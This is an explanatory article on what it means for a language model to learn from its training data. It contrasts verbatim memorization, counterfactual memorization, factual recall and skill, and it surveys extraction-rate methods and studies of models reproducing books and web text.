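# Verbatim memorization, factual recall and skill: what a language model learned from its training data

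## Four meanings of "the model learned it"

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. It gets these probabilities from its training corpus, the text it was trained on, which for current models runs to trillions of tokens. "The model learned this from its data" can mean that the model can reproduce a passage exactly, that one document changed what it predicts, that it can state a fact when someone asks for it in new words, or that it can carry out a procedure on a case its corpus did not contain. Each claim needs its own test, and a model can pass one and fail another.

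### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the training software runs the model over text from the corpus, and at every position the model gives each possible next token a probability. The software then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7. The software works out how a small change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model) would alter the loss, and shifts them all slightly to lower it. It repeats this for batch after batch of text. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in large language models, describes two later stages. Developers train the model on example prompts with responses, and then on human ratings of its answers. Both stages adjust the same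 weights.

Training produces no list of what the model has learned. Each page makes many small changes to the model's weights, and other pages change the same weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines this process in Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from many points in training. The researchers split each change in the loss on a given sequence into a part due to the sequence's own appearance in training, a part due to other text, and a part due to weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights. For memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the corpus, other text kept raising the loss, which suggests that they stayed memorized only through repetition. Other text hardly raised the loss on memorized sequences that occur five times or fewer. The sample was small,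 with 32 sequences of each kind, and the researchers simulated the updates instead of replaying the original ones. They could also remove memorization by altering a small set of influential weights, so memorization is localized to some extent, although no weight is labeled with the page that changed it.

A language model is also too small to hold a full copy of its corpus. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random bit strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and estimated that a GPT-type model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the estimate, which comes from far smaller models, holds at that size, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per token. Most of the text can survive only as general patterns,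 but some passages do survive intact. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-J, an open model, had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training data.

### One web page and four questions

Suppose that a training corpus contains a page from the website of Tebbutt Clocks, an invented workshop. The page names the owner, Joan Tebbutt, who founded the workshop in 1968, and gives her phone number, 01632 960417. It also explains how to regulate a pendulum clock. A clock that loses time needs a shorter pendulum, so the bob (the weight at the end) has to go up, and a clock that gains time needs a longer one. For small errors, the percentage change in length must be twice the percentage error in the clock's rate. The page gives the example of a longcase clock with a 994-millimetre pendulum that loses one minute a day, which is one part in 1,440. The bob must rise by 994 × 2/1,440, or about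 1.4 millimetres.

A model has memorized a text verbatim if it can reproduce the text exactly. In the usual test, described in *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), researchers split a training text into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix and check whether it produces the suffix. The model passes this test on the Tebbutt page if, given the opening lines, it continues with the phone number and the rest, token for token. If it moves a comma or swaps a word, the result is approximate memorization, meaning a near copy within some stated distance of the original.

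An exact match does not show why the model produced the text. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that many models can count from 1 to 1000 and would not need to have trained on that exact string to do so. To estimate how often this matters, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, checked whether a suffix was likely only after its own prefix or also after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorized turned out to be common text that was also likely after random prefixes. By this test, the phone number on the Tebbutt page would probably count as memorized, but "open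 Monday to Friday" probably would not.

Counterfactual memorization measures how much difference a particular page made to the model. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the gap in accuracy on a document between models trained with it and models trained without it. In this sense, a model learned the page if the gap is large. In a corpus of news articles, one announcement in capital letters had a gap of 65 percentage points, while a notice about stock options, which existed in many near-identical versions, had a gap of under 4. The result can differ from that of the verbatim test. If a hundred business directories had copied the Tebbutt page, a model might recite it perfectly, but removing the original from the corpus would change almost nothing.

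Psychologists distinguish two kinds of memory that people can put into words: episodic memory, of particular events, and semantic memory, of general knowledge such as grammar and facts. Zhang and colleagues drew on this distinction. They want models to acquire semantic memory and avoid episodic memory, and their measure is meant to capture the episodic kind. The analogy is useful but loose. The year a workshop was founded is a fact, so its content is semantic, but if only one web page gives the year, the model's knowledge of it depends on that page.

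In factual recall, a model answers a question about a fact without being given the source text. Asked "How long ago did Joan Tebbutt start her business?", it has learned the fact if its answer fits 1968, even if it cannot reproduce a single line of the Tebbutt page. Researchers call this closed-book answering; with the page in the prompt, it would be open-book and would test reading. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who trained models on articles about invented events so that no earlier knowledge could help, note that models very often learn facts without memorizing verbatim any document that contains them.

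The model has learned a skill if it can use the procedure on a clock that appears nowhere in its corpus. If a mantel clock with a pendulum of 250 millimetres gains two minutes a day, for example, the bob must go down by 250 × 2 × 2/1,440, or about 0.7 millimetres. One right answer could be luck, so the model must answer correctly across many lengths and errors. Reciting the rule does not count. Hartmann and colleagues likewise observe that a model can hold an algorithm as a description of its steps or as a behaviour that it executes. A right answer to the page's own worked case is not enough either, because the model may have memorized it. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small model on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face. The model first memorized the training examples, then acquired the general algorithm,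 and only later shed the memorized answers. In the first phase, it would have looked competent on every sum it had trained on.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, contrast addition, where learning the rule is better than storing every possible sum, with the capital of France, which a network probably has to store. In their mathematical model, a fixed rule labels most of the training examples and the rest get random labels. A single network with enough spare parameters can learn the rule well enough to apply it to new inputs and also reproduce the random labels it trained on, although in some kinds of network the settings that are best for the rule make the network worse at recalling those labels. Their "facts" are answers to inputs repeated exactly from training, so the result bears more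 on storage than on recalling a fact when the question is reworded.

In real models, the two abilities seem to come from different sources. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on a model's answers. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For reasoning questions it mostly did not, and the influential documents tended to show how to reach a solution. A model that can regulate the mantel clock may therefore have learned little of that skill from Joan Tebbutt and much of it from pages of school physics.

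### A wider taxonomy

The four senses do not exhaust what a model can take from text. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish six kinds of memorized information:

- verbatim text, such as the Tebbutt page itself;
- facts, such as the founding year;
- ideas and algorithms, such as the rule for moving the bob;
- writing styles, such as the way Joan Tebbutt phrases her advice;
- distributional properties, meaning features of the corpus as a whole, such as the share of its pages that come from small businesses;
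- alignment goals, the aims that developers instil in the later training stages, such as harmlessness.

Verbatim memorization, factual recall and skill correspond roughly to the first three entries, though under skill Hartmann and colleagues include only simple algorithms that require little generalization. Counterfactual memorization has no entry because it is a way of measuring that applies to more than one kind of content. For instance, Hartmann and colleagues suggest removing every statement of a fact from the corpus and checking whether the model still gives it. If it does, the model must be able to work the fact out. Styles and distributional properties need different methods, such as asking whether an expert in authorship could tell the model's imitation from genuine text.

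### What a model stores and what anyone can extract

All of these tests examine a model's output, which shows only part of what the model has stored. Hartmann and colleagues point out that anything a model has learned about its training data must be in the weights in some form, so one could define memorization as whatever the weights store. Nobody can apply that definition, because it would require a complete account of what the model had learned. Researchers instead measure what they can extract, which underestimates what is stored whenever a better extraction method exists. How much they extract depends on the prompt and on the decoding algorithm, the rule that turns probabilities into text. A filter on the output can keep the Tebbutt phone number from reaching users while the number stays in the weights, where someone with a copy of the model might be able to extract it.

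Models can fail to recall many of the facts they encode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in the setting of its original passage, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, from the workshop to the year and from the year to the workshop). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. Even "encoded" is judged from behaviour here, and a model may hold more than any passage brings out. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents an extreme case in which a model held the right answer internally but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts. A negative result on any of the four tests therefore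 means only that the method did not detect the learning it tested for.

A right answer can also be mistaken for recall, since it can come from reasoning or from a plausible invention that happens to be true. If a local newspaper in the corpus reported that Tebbutt Clocks turned fifty in 2018, a model could work out the founding year, 1968, without retaining anything from the workshop's own page.

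### No agreed line between memorization and generalization

Hartmann and colleagues define memorization roughly, as "learning that involves only little generalization". They acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorization and generalization, and they rely on intuition to set the scope of their survey. Later work has added more definitions, but researchers still haven't agreed on one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists definitions based on exact match, approximate match and differences in loss, all in current use. Morris and colleagues measure memorization by how many more bits a model saves in encoding a text than a reference model of the general data would.

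Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a model has memorized a string only once it predicts the string better than it ever could have by learning from all the other training strings. They support this with a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of that speaker's performance is memorization.

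They then applied three measures to the same training runs, in an artificial language with three strings of different frequency. With a fixed threshold on the loss, the most frequent string counted as memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others followed after 10 and 12. The counterfactual measure and their own both reversed that order. An artificial language is very different from web text, but the measures disagree because they define memorization differently, so there is no reason to expect the disagreement to disappear on ordinary text. A claim that a model "memorized" the Tebbutt page therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

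| Sense | Test on the Tebbutt page | Claim that a yes can support |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | Prompt with the opening and compare the continuation with the real page | The model can output this text, which matters for privacy and copying |
| Counterfactual memorization | Compare models trained with the page and without it | This page made the difference to how well the model predicts it |
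| Factual recall | Ask for the founding year in new words, with no source supplied | The model can give the fact to someone who has never seen the page |
| Skill | Set clocks with other pendulum lengths and other errors | The model can do the task on new cases, as a claim of dangerous ability also requires |

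## Testing whether a model can reproduce a text

Researchers run the verbatim test on many sequences from the training corpus, each split into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The extraction rate is the share of sequences for which the model's continuation of the prefix matches the suffix. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) take this test from papers by Carlini and colleagues in 2021 and 2022 and by Nasr and colleagues in 2023, and note that developers now routinely report extraction rates when they release a model. The 2022 paper used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and suffixes of 50, while the developers of Pythia used 32 tokens for each. Most of this work used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and counted only exact matches. Each of these choices affects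 the extraction rate, sometimes by a factor of five or more.

### Choosing and splitting the text

The average memorization rate across a random sample of the corpus may be a poor guide to how much of any one text a model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta had trained it on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The model had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

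To test a single book, the researchers used a sliding window. They took a 100-token sequence from the start of the book, moved ten characters forward, took another, and continued to the end, which gave about 27,000 overlapping sequences for *The Great Gatsby*. They overlapped the sequences because nobody outside the developer knows how the training software divided the book, and because a model that fails to reproduce a passage from one starting point may succeed from another.

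A model reproduces more memorized text when it is given a longer prefix. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. A long prefix does not make every text predictable. They extracted only the copyright notice from a novel published after the model's training, whatever the prefix length.

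Text placed before the prefix can also change the result, which matters for products that add retrieved documents to a user's prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) scored 50,000 web passages in three chat models, using the prefix alone, the prefix after a related document, and the prefix after an unrelated one. They counted a suffix as exposed if its probability exceeded about one in nine million, a lenient threshold, so many of these "exposed" passages would hardly ever appear in practice. Passages far above the threshold almost always stayed above it when a document was added. Passages near the threshold often crossed it, more of them downwards than upwards, so the added documents reduced the total number of exposed passages but also exposed some new ones. The added documents mattered much less with 128-token prefixes than with 32-token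 ones.

Short suffixes produce false positives. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that corpus and 5,000 from articles written after its training. With ten-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the new ones. The model could therefore reach about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate without having memorized the passages. With 50-token suffixes, which give far better evidence of memorization, the rates fell to 0.74 per cent for the training passages and 0.04 per cent for the new ones, and the second figure came from one passage that turned out not to be new.

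Suffix length can affect which of two models seems to have memorized more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares two models with nearly identical benchmark scores, one trained in the usual left-to-right order and one trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text. By an exact-match measure, the left-to-right model had memorized more passages overall, 3,279 against 2,230. The gap-filling model overtook it on passages that occurred often enough in the training data, but longer suffixes required more repetitions for this to happen.

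### Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Greedy decoding gives the same continuation every time. Many products instead draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different continuations. A common scheme, top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, draws only from the 40 most probable tokens.

Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures how often a suffix would appear. Let *q* be the probability that a single attempt gives the exact suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each calculated with the prefix and all the earlier suffix tokens in place. The probability of seeing the suffix at least once in *n* independent attempts is then

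P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Small differences per token add up quickly over 50 tokens:

| Average probability per token | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 0.014% | 0.14% |

The average is the geometric mean, the value that would give the same product if every token had it. If this average is 0.90, a tester who samples once will almost certainly report a failure, but one who samples a hundred times with the same model and passage has a 40 per cent chance of reporting a success.

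The tester can find *q* without drawing samples by running the model once over the whole passage and using the probability it assigns to each token. This takes no more computation than a greedy test but requires access to those probabilities. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the formula's results.

Greedy decoding can overstate or understate how likely a model is to reproduce a text. If every token in a suffix has a probability of 0.90, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time because each token is the most probable one, but a user who samples would see it about once in 200 attempts. Greedy decoding failed to reproduce one passage that Hayes and colleagues tested on Pythia 12B, although sampling often could. It matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix, then chose a wrong token because the true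 one was only the second most probable, and never returned to the text. With top-40 sampling, the full suffix had a probability of 16.2 per cent, or about one attempt in six.

On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training corpus, the greedy extraction rate was 1.3 per cent for Pythia 2.8B and 3.07 per cent for Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts at top-40 sampling, the rates would reach 9.04 and 16.07 per cent, but no higher, because this method can never produce a suffix containing a token outside the 40 most probable. With few attempts, sampling extracts fewer passages than greedy decoding. If a passage counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing at least once, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 attempts to match its greedy rate. The choice of method can also change which model has the higher rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy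 rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under repeated sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

Even with many attempts, a model seems unlikely to reproduce a text by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on emails from outside its training corpus. With 500,000 attempts, only 0.3 per cent of those emails had a 90 per cent chance of appearing, against 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails. Cooper and colleagues, in their study of books, counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. In the novel published after training, no passage had a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Their threshold is therefore very cautious and probably misses a good deal of memorized text.

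*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison. The researchers paired each book in the training corpus with a recent book by the same author, removed quotations of older text from the recent book, and set the threshold at the highest probability of any remaining passage. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user was likely to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that both exceeds the threshold and can appear within a realistic number of attempts.

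### Exact copies and near copies

Exact matching counts a passage with one changed comma as a failure. The usual remedy is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Calculating it for a single greedy continuation takes little compute. Sampling is much harder to test this way because the tester needs the combined probability of every near copy, and a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with only two tokens changed.

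Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate the probability of a near-verbatim copy with less computation. Their method builds up many continuations in parallel, keeps the 20 most probable at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix. The total is a lower bound because the method can miss some near copies. The method takes about as much computation as 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate by sampling can take about 100,000 samples.

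Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data, using both greedy and probabilistic extraction and counting exact and near copies for each. Greedy decoding gave an extraction rate of 0.61 per cent for exact copies and 1.62 per cent when near copies were accepted. Probabilistic extraction gave 1.42 per cent for exact copies and 2.57 per cent for near copies, more than four times the lowest rate. On Wikipedia text from after the model's training, the rates stayed near zero in all four tests, so chance matches under a looser standard do not explain the increase.

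Near copies often differ from the original in trivial ways. In one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the combined probability of the near copies was 77.7 per cent. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the novel were extractable only if near copies counted, and the exact text of 1,289 of these had a probability of zero. The 7B version had only 76 such passages. Exact matching can therefore understate how much more a larger model has memorized than a smaller one.

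### Base models and chat models

The test suits base models, which have only been pretrained and continue whatever text they get. A chat model, which has been trained further, may comment on the opening of a web page instead of continuing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore used only base models for their work on books. Satvaty and colleagues could use chat models because they calculated the probability of the true suffix instead of having the model write it. A chat model that fails to continue a text may have memorized it just as well as the base model it was trained from.

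A test of a chat model can also give a false positive. If the prompt contains the passage and an instruction to repeat it, a capable model will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested the chat model OLMo 2 32B Instruct this way on 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model repeated both kinds at the same rate. The prompt must therefore not contain the text that the model is supposed to supply.

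*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) documents extraction of book text from deployed products too, although it does not always succeed.

### Books in open-weight models

In the largest of these studies, from 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They report coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold. The figures below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta over its training data. The developers of all three models had used Books3.

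| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

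Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The exceptions were often popular titles in large models, but popularity and model size do not fully predict memorization. Llama 3.1 70B had about 49 per cent coverage of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had about 4 and 6 per cent. The researchers chose half of the 200 books by hand, including well-known titles and works by authors in the lawsuit, so the results do not show what share of all books a model has memorized.

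High coverage means that the model can generate each piece of a book when given the true text just before it. It does not mean that the model can generate the whole book in one go, although this nearly happened in one extreme case. Starting from the first few words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B generated almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

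A match also doesn't show which document the model learned the words from. The developers of Phi 4 did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues extracted four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. The passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and Phi 4 very likely learned them from other sources.

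### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Models can reproduce a passage for quite different reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that Pythia models could reproduce in a test with 32-token prefixes and 32-token suffixes. They distinguished three kinds:

- Recitation is the reproduction of text with at least six duplicates in the corpus, such as software licences, liturgy and the standard wording of web pages.
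- Reconstruction is the completion of a pattern, such as one phrase over and over or a list of rising numbers.
- Recollection covers everything else, meaning text that is neither common nor an obvious pattern.

The model's average uncertainty about a sequence is a good guide to whether it has memorized the sequence for rare sequences, but not for very common ones. The limit is six because the difference between memorized and other sequences was greatest at six duplicates.

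Most of the memorized sequences in every model were recitation. Recollection grew fastest with size, from 4.49 per cent of memorized sequences in the model with 70 million weights to 11.34 per cent in the one with 12 billion. Reconstruction hardly grew, which suggests that even the smallest models had learned to continue simple patterns. Recollection matters most for privacy, since a private detail is likely to be rare. But the category includes every memorized sequence that fits neither of the other two, and the researchers' rules recognize only two kinds of pattern. Much of the recollected code followed other templates, and much of the recollected prose was legal or religious text that may differ only slightly from common versions.

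These categories depend on a list of sequences that passed the 32-token test. When Eichin and colleagues, who studied the training dynamics of memorization in September 2026, repeated the test on sequences from that list, between 10 and 20 per cent failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the researchers suspect the cause was tiny numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used in the original test. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one ranks first, and a single changed token makes a sequence fail. The researchers do not think this undermines their own analysis, but they question whether strict 32-token extraction is a robust definition of verbatim memorization.

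The definition also misses gradual learning. After 10,000 training steps, the 1-billion-weight Pythia model already ranked the correct token first more than 80 per cent of the time on sequences it would eventually memorize. Yet even halfway through training, only about half of those sequences passed the full test. Probabilistic extraction handles both problems better, because a near tie between two tokens barely changes the probability of the suffix, and that probability can rise long before greedy decoding gets every token right.

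### Testing the Tebbutt page

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model will give out the phone number on the Tebbutt Clocks page. The number must be in the suffix, not in the prefix. To see how the settings affect the result, assume the number takes up 3 of the 50 suffix tokens, and the model gives each of those 3 a probability of 0.3 and each of the other 47 a probability of 0.98. The model then produces the exact suffix in about 1 per cent of attempts, and has about a 65 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts. Greedy decoding will never produce the exact suffix if another token is more probable at any of the number's three positions.

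Only an exact match should count as reproducing a phone number. With a limit of five edits, an output with three wrong tokens would pass. If a wrong number does not disturb the rest of the text, at least 39 per cent of attempts would then count as successes, and nearly all of them would contain the wrong number. Edit distance is a sensible measure for a chapter of a novel, where a changed comma hardly matters.

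A suffix that contains only the phone number would be a better test than one of 50 tokens. Long suffixes are useful for ordinary prose, which a model can often predict without having memorized it. A model that guessed the last six digits of a phone number at random would be right one time in a million. A correct answer counts as recollection if only Joan Tebbutt's page contains the number, and as recitation if enough directories have copied the passage.

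Even a rare success could do harm. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check a phone number or a card number by other means, so someone who gets the right one among many wrong ones may be able to tell which it is. A short series of failed attempts therefore gives little reassurance. If 100 samples all fail to give the number, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the model's chance of producing it is below about 3 per cent per attempt.

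A model that fails to reproduce a page may still have trained on it, since models do not memorize everything they train on. It may even have memorized the page, and a longer prefix, a different starting point or more attempts might bring the text out.

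## Testing whether one document made the difference

An extraction test can show that a model reproduces a text, but not which document it learned the text from. To find out, researchers measure counterfactual memorization by comparing models trained with a particular document to models trained without it.

### The definition

Zhang and colleagues define the score of a document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) when x is in S] − E[M(A(S), x) when x is not in S].

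S is a random subset of the corpus, A is the training procedure, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well that model predicts x. For M, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the true preceding text at each position and measured how often its most probable next token was correct. E is an average over many subsets and over randomness in training, such as the starting weights.

Suppose models trained on a certain news report predict 92 per cent of its tokens correctly, and models not trained on it predict 35 per cent. The report's score is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, so most of what the first group gets right depends on having trained on the report. For a copy of a standard software licence, the two figures might be 97 and 95 per cent, which gives a score of only 0.02. If the models miss only the name and year at the top, both groups can recite the rest of the licence, so reciting it doesn't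 depend on having trained on this copy.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) points out that an extraction test is a counterfactual test in which the tester assumes that the second term is zero, meaning that no model could reproduce the text without training on it. The paper considers this assumption reasonable for a long and complex text. For a short or simple text, the assumption confuses memorization with how predictable the text is.

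Zhang and colleagues estimate the score by training a fixed number of models, each on its own random subset of the corpus, and using the same models for every document. Suppose there are four models, and a news report is in the first and third subsets while a recipe is in the second and third. The news report's score is the average for models 1 and 3 minus the average for models 2 and 4. The recipe's score is the average for models 2 and 3 minus the average for models 1 and 4. Comparing two models that differ in a single document would require a new pair for every document, and random variation between training runs would obscure the effect.

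### Four hundred small models

Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random 25 per cent of the documents, for 60 epochs, or passes through the data. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. Document rankings from small groups of models were inconsistent, but those from separate groups of about 100 to 200 models agreed closely, so 400 seems to be enough.

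The scores for some of the news documents were:

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| An announcement about job discrimination, all in capital letters | 0.65 |
| A page partly in Arabic | 0.58 |
| A recipe for soup, set out as a list | 0.58 |
| A report about a suspended student in Texas | 0.28 |
| Two templated notices about new stock options | 0.04 each |

On average, the models correctly predicted 47.6 per cent of the tokens in news articles they had trained on and 31.1 per cent in articles held back for checking. The difference gives a typical score of about 0.17. The report about the student scored well above that, and reports of specific events often had intermediate to high scores. The highest scores were mostly for pages with an odd format, which are hard to predict for a model that has not trained on them.

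A score can be low because other documents contain the same text, or because the text is easy to predict anyway. It can also be low because the text is so hard that even the models trained on it did not learn it, as happened with some badly formatted pages. Anyone who reports a score should therefore give both terms as well as the difference.

About 38,000 of the news documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the counterfactual score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. This is because a model that did not train on a document may still have trained on a near-duplicate, and each extra near-duplicate makes this more likely. If a document has one near-duplicate, 75 per cent of the models that did not train on the document did not train on the near-duplicate either. If it has ten, only about 6 per cent of those models trained on none of them.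 Duplication raises the extraction rate, however, because a model is more likely to reproduce a text that occurs more often in the corpus.

Because the experiment trains models on small subsets, it can overstate how much difference it would make to delete one page from a full corpus. If a corpus contains two copies of a page and a developer deletes one, the model will still train on the other. In the experiment, by the same arithmetic, three-quarters of the models in the "without" group had trained on neither copy.

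Zhang and colleagues also used the 400 models to measure how training on one document affects the prediction of another. They call this counterfactual influence, and calculate it in the same way as memorization, except that they measure performance on the second document. One news agency report, about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, had a memorization score of 0.165. Training on it raised accuracy by 0.121 on an almost identical report from another website, which none of the models had trained on. For two reports on the same recall of turkey meat, which shared less wording, the influence was 0.036. Strong influence usually came with a lot of shared text, so these experiments give little evidence that one document taught the models a fact they could use when it was worded differently. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models might show such an effect.

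### How far the results apply to larger models

Current models have far more than 112 million weights, and their developers usually train them on most of their text only once or a few times. Zhang and colleagues found that their models began to overfit, or get worse at predicting new text, after about 5 of the 60 epochs. Memorization kept growing after that, so the scores are probably much higher than they would have been after a single pass.

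Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) make a more realistic comparison in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and fitted ten experiments into this one training run by changing 1.8 per cent of the tokens. In one experiment, they inserted whole batches of ordinary text that the original model had never trained on. The new model became much better at predicting each batch just after training on it, but the advantage faded until the new model did about as well as the original. On average, a single pass over ordinary text seems to leave little lasting trace, although the average could hide a few pages that the model retained.

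Model size has the opposite effect. Lesci and colleagues studied the Pythia models during their first pass through the data and found that larger models memorized more text and retained it longer. The smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorization. Current models are larger than those of Zhang and colleagues, which should raise the scores, but they also differ in a way that should lower them, so we can't assume that a figure such as 0.65 applies to them. The ranking of texts by score is more likely to hold, because a text with many near copies will have a low score in a model of any size.

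Lesci and colleagues also point out that the score describes a training procedure rather than any single model, because it is an average over many training runs. A page with a low score could still have made a large difference to the model a company released, perhaps because it happened to come near the end of training.

### Completing text that the model never trained on

If a model can recite a text because it trained on a particular document, deleting that document and retraining should stop it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded each case where greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion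 weights completed 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text, about 99.95 per cent of the corpus. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

Near-duplicates explain most of these cases. Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for a few of the sequences, chosen at random, and found near copies every time. One genealogy site, for example, used the same sentences on its pages for different surnames, so deleting the exact opening of one page leaves almost the same words on the others.

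A stricter filter removed any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The retrained model completed only about 1 per cent of the sequences, but the filter had also removed about 31 per cent of the corpus. Many of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. In models of this size, Liu and colleagues found no completions that went beyond reconstructing similar texts or continuing a recognizable pattern.

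Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with exact deletion in their single training run. They took 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B had memorized, many of them from software licences and other boilerplate, and replaced every exact copy in the training data with other text. The retrained model still completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences. Even if the original model could complete all 1,000, training on the exact copies accounted for at most 26 percentage points of its success. Deleting one copy of each would presumably have made less difference.

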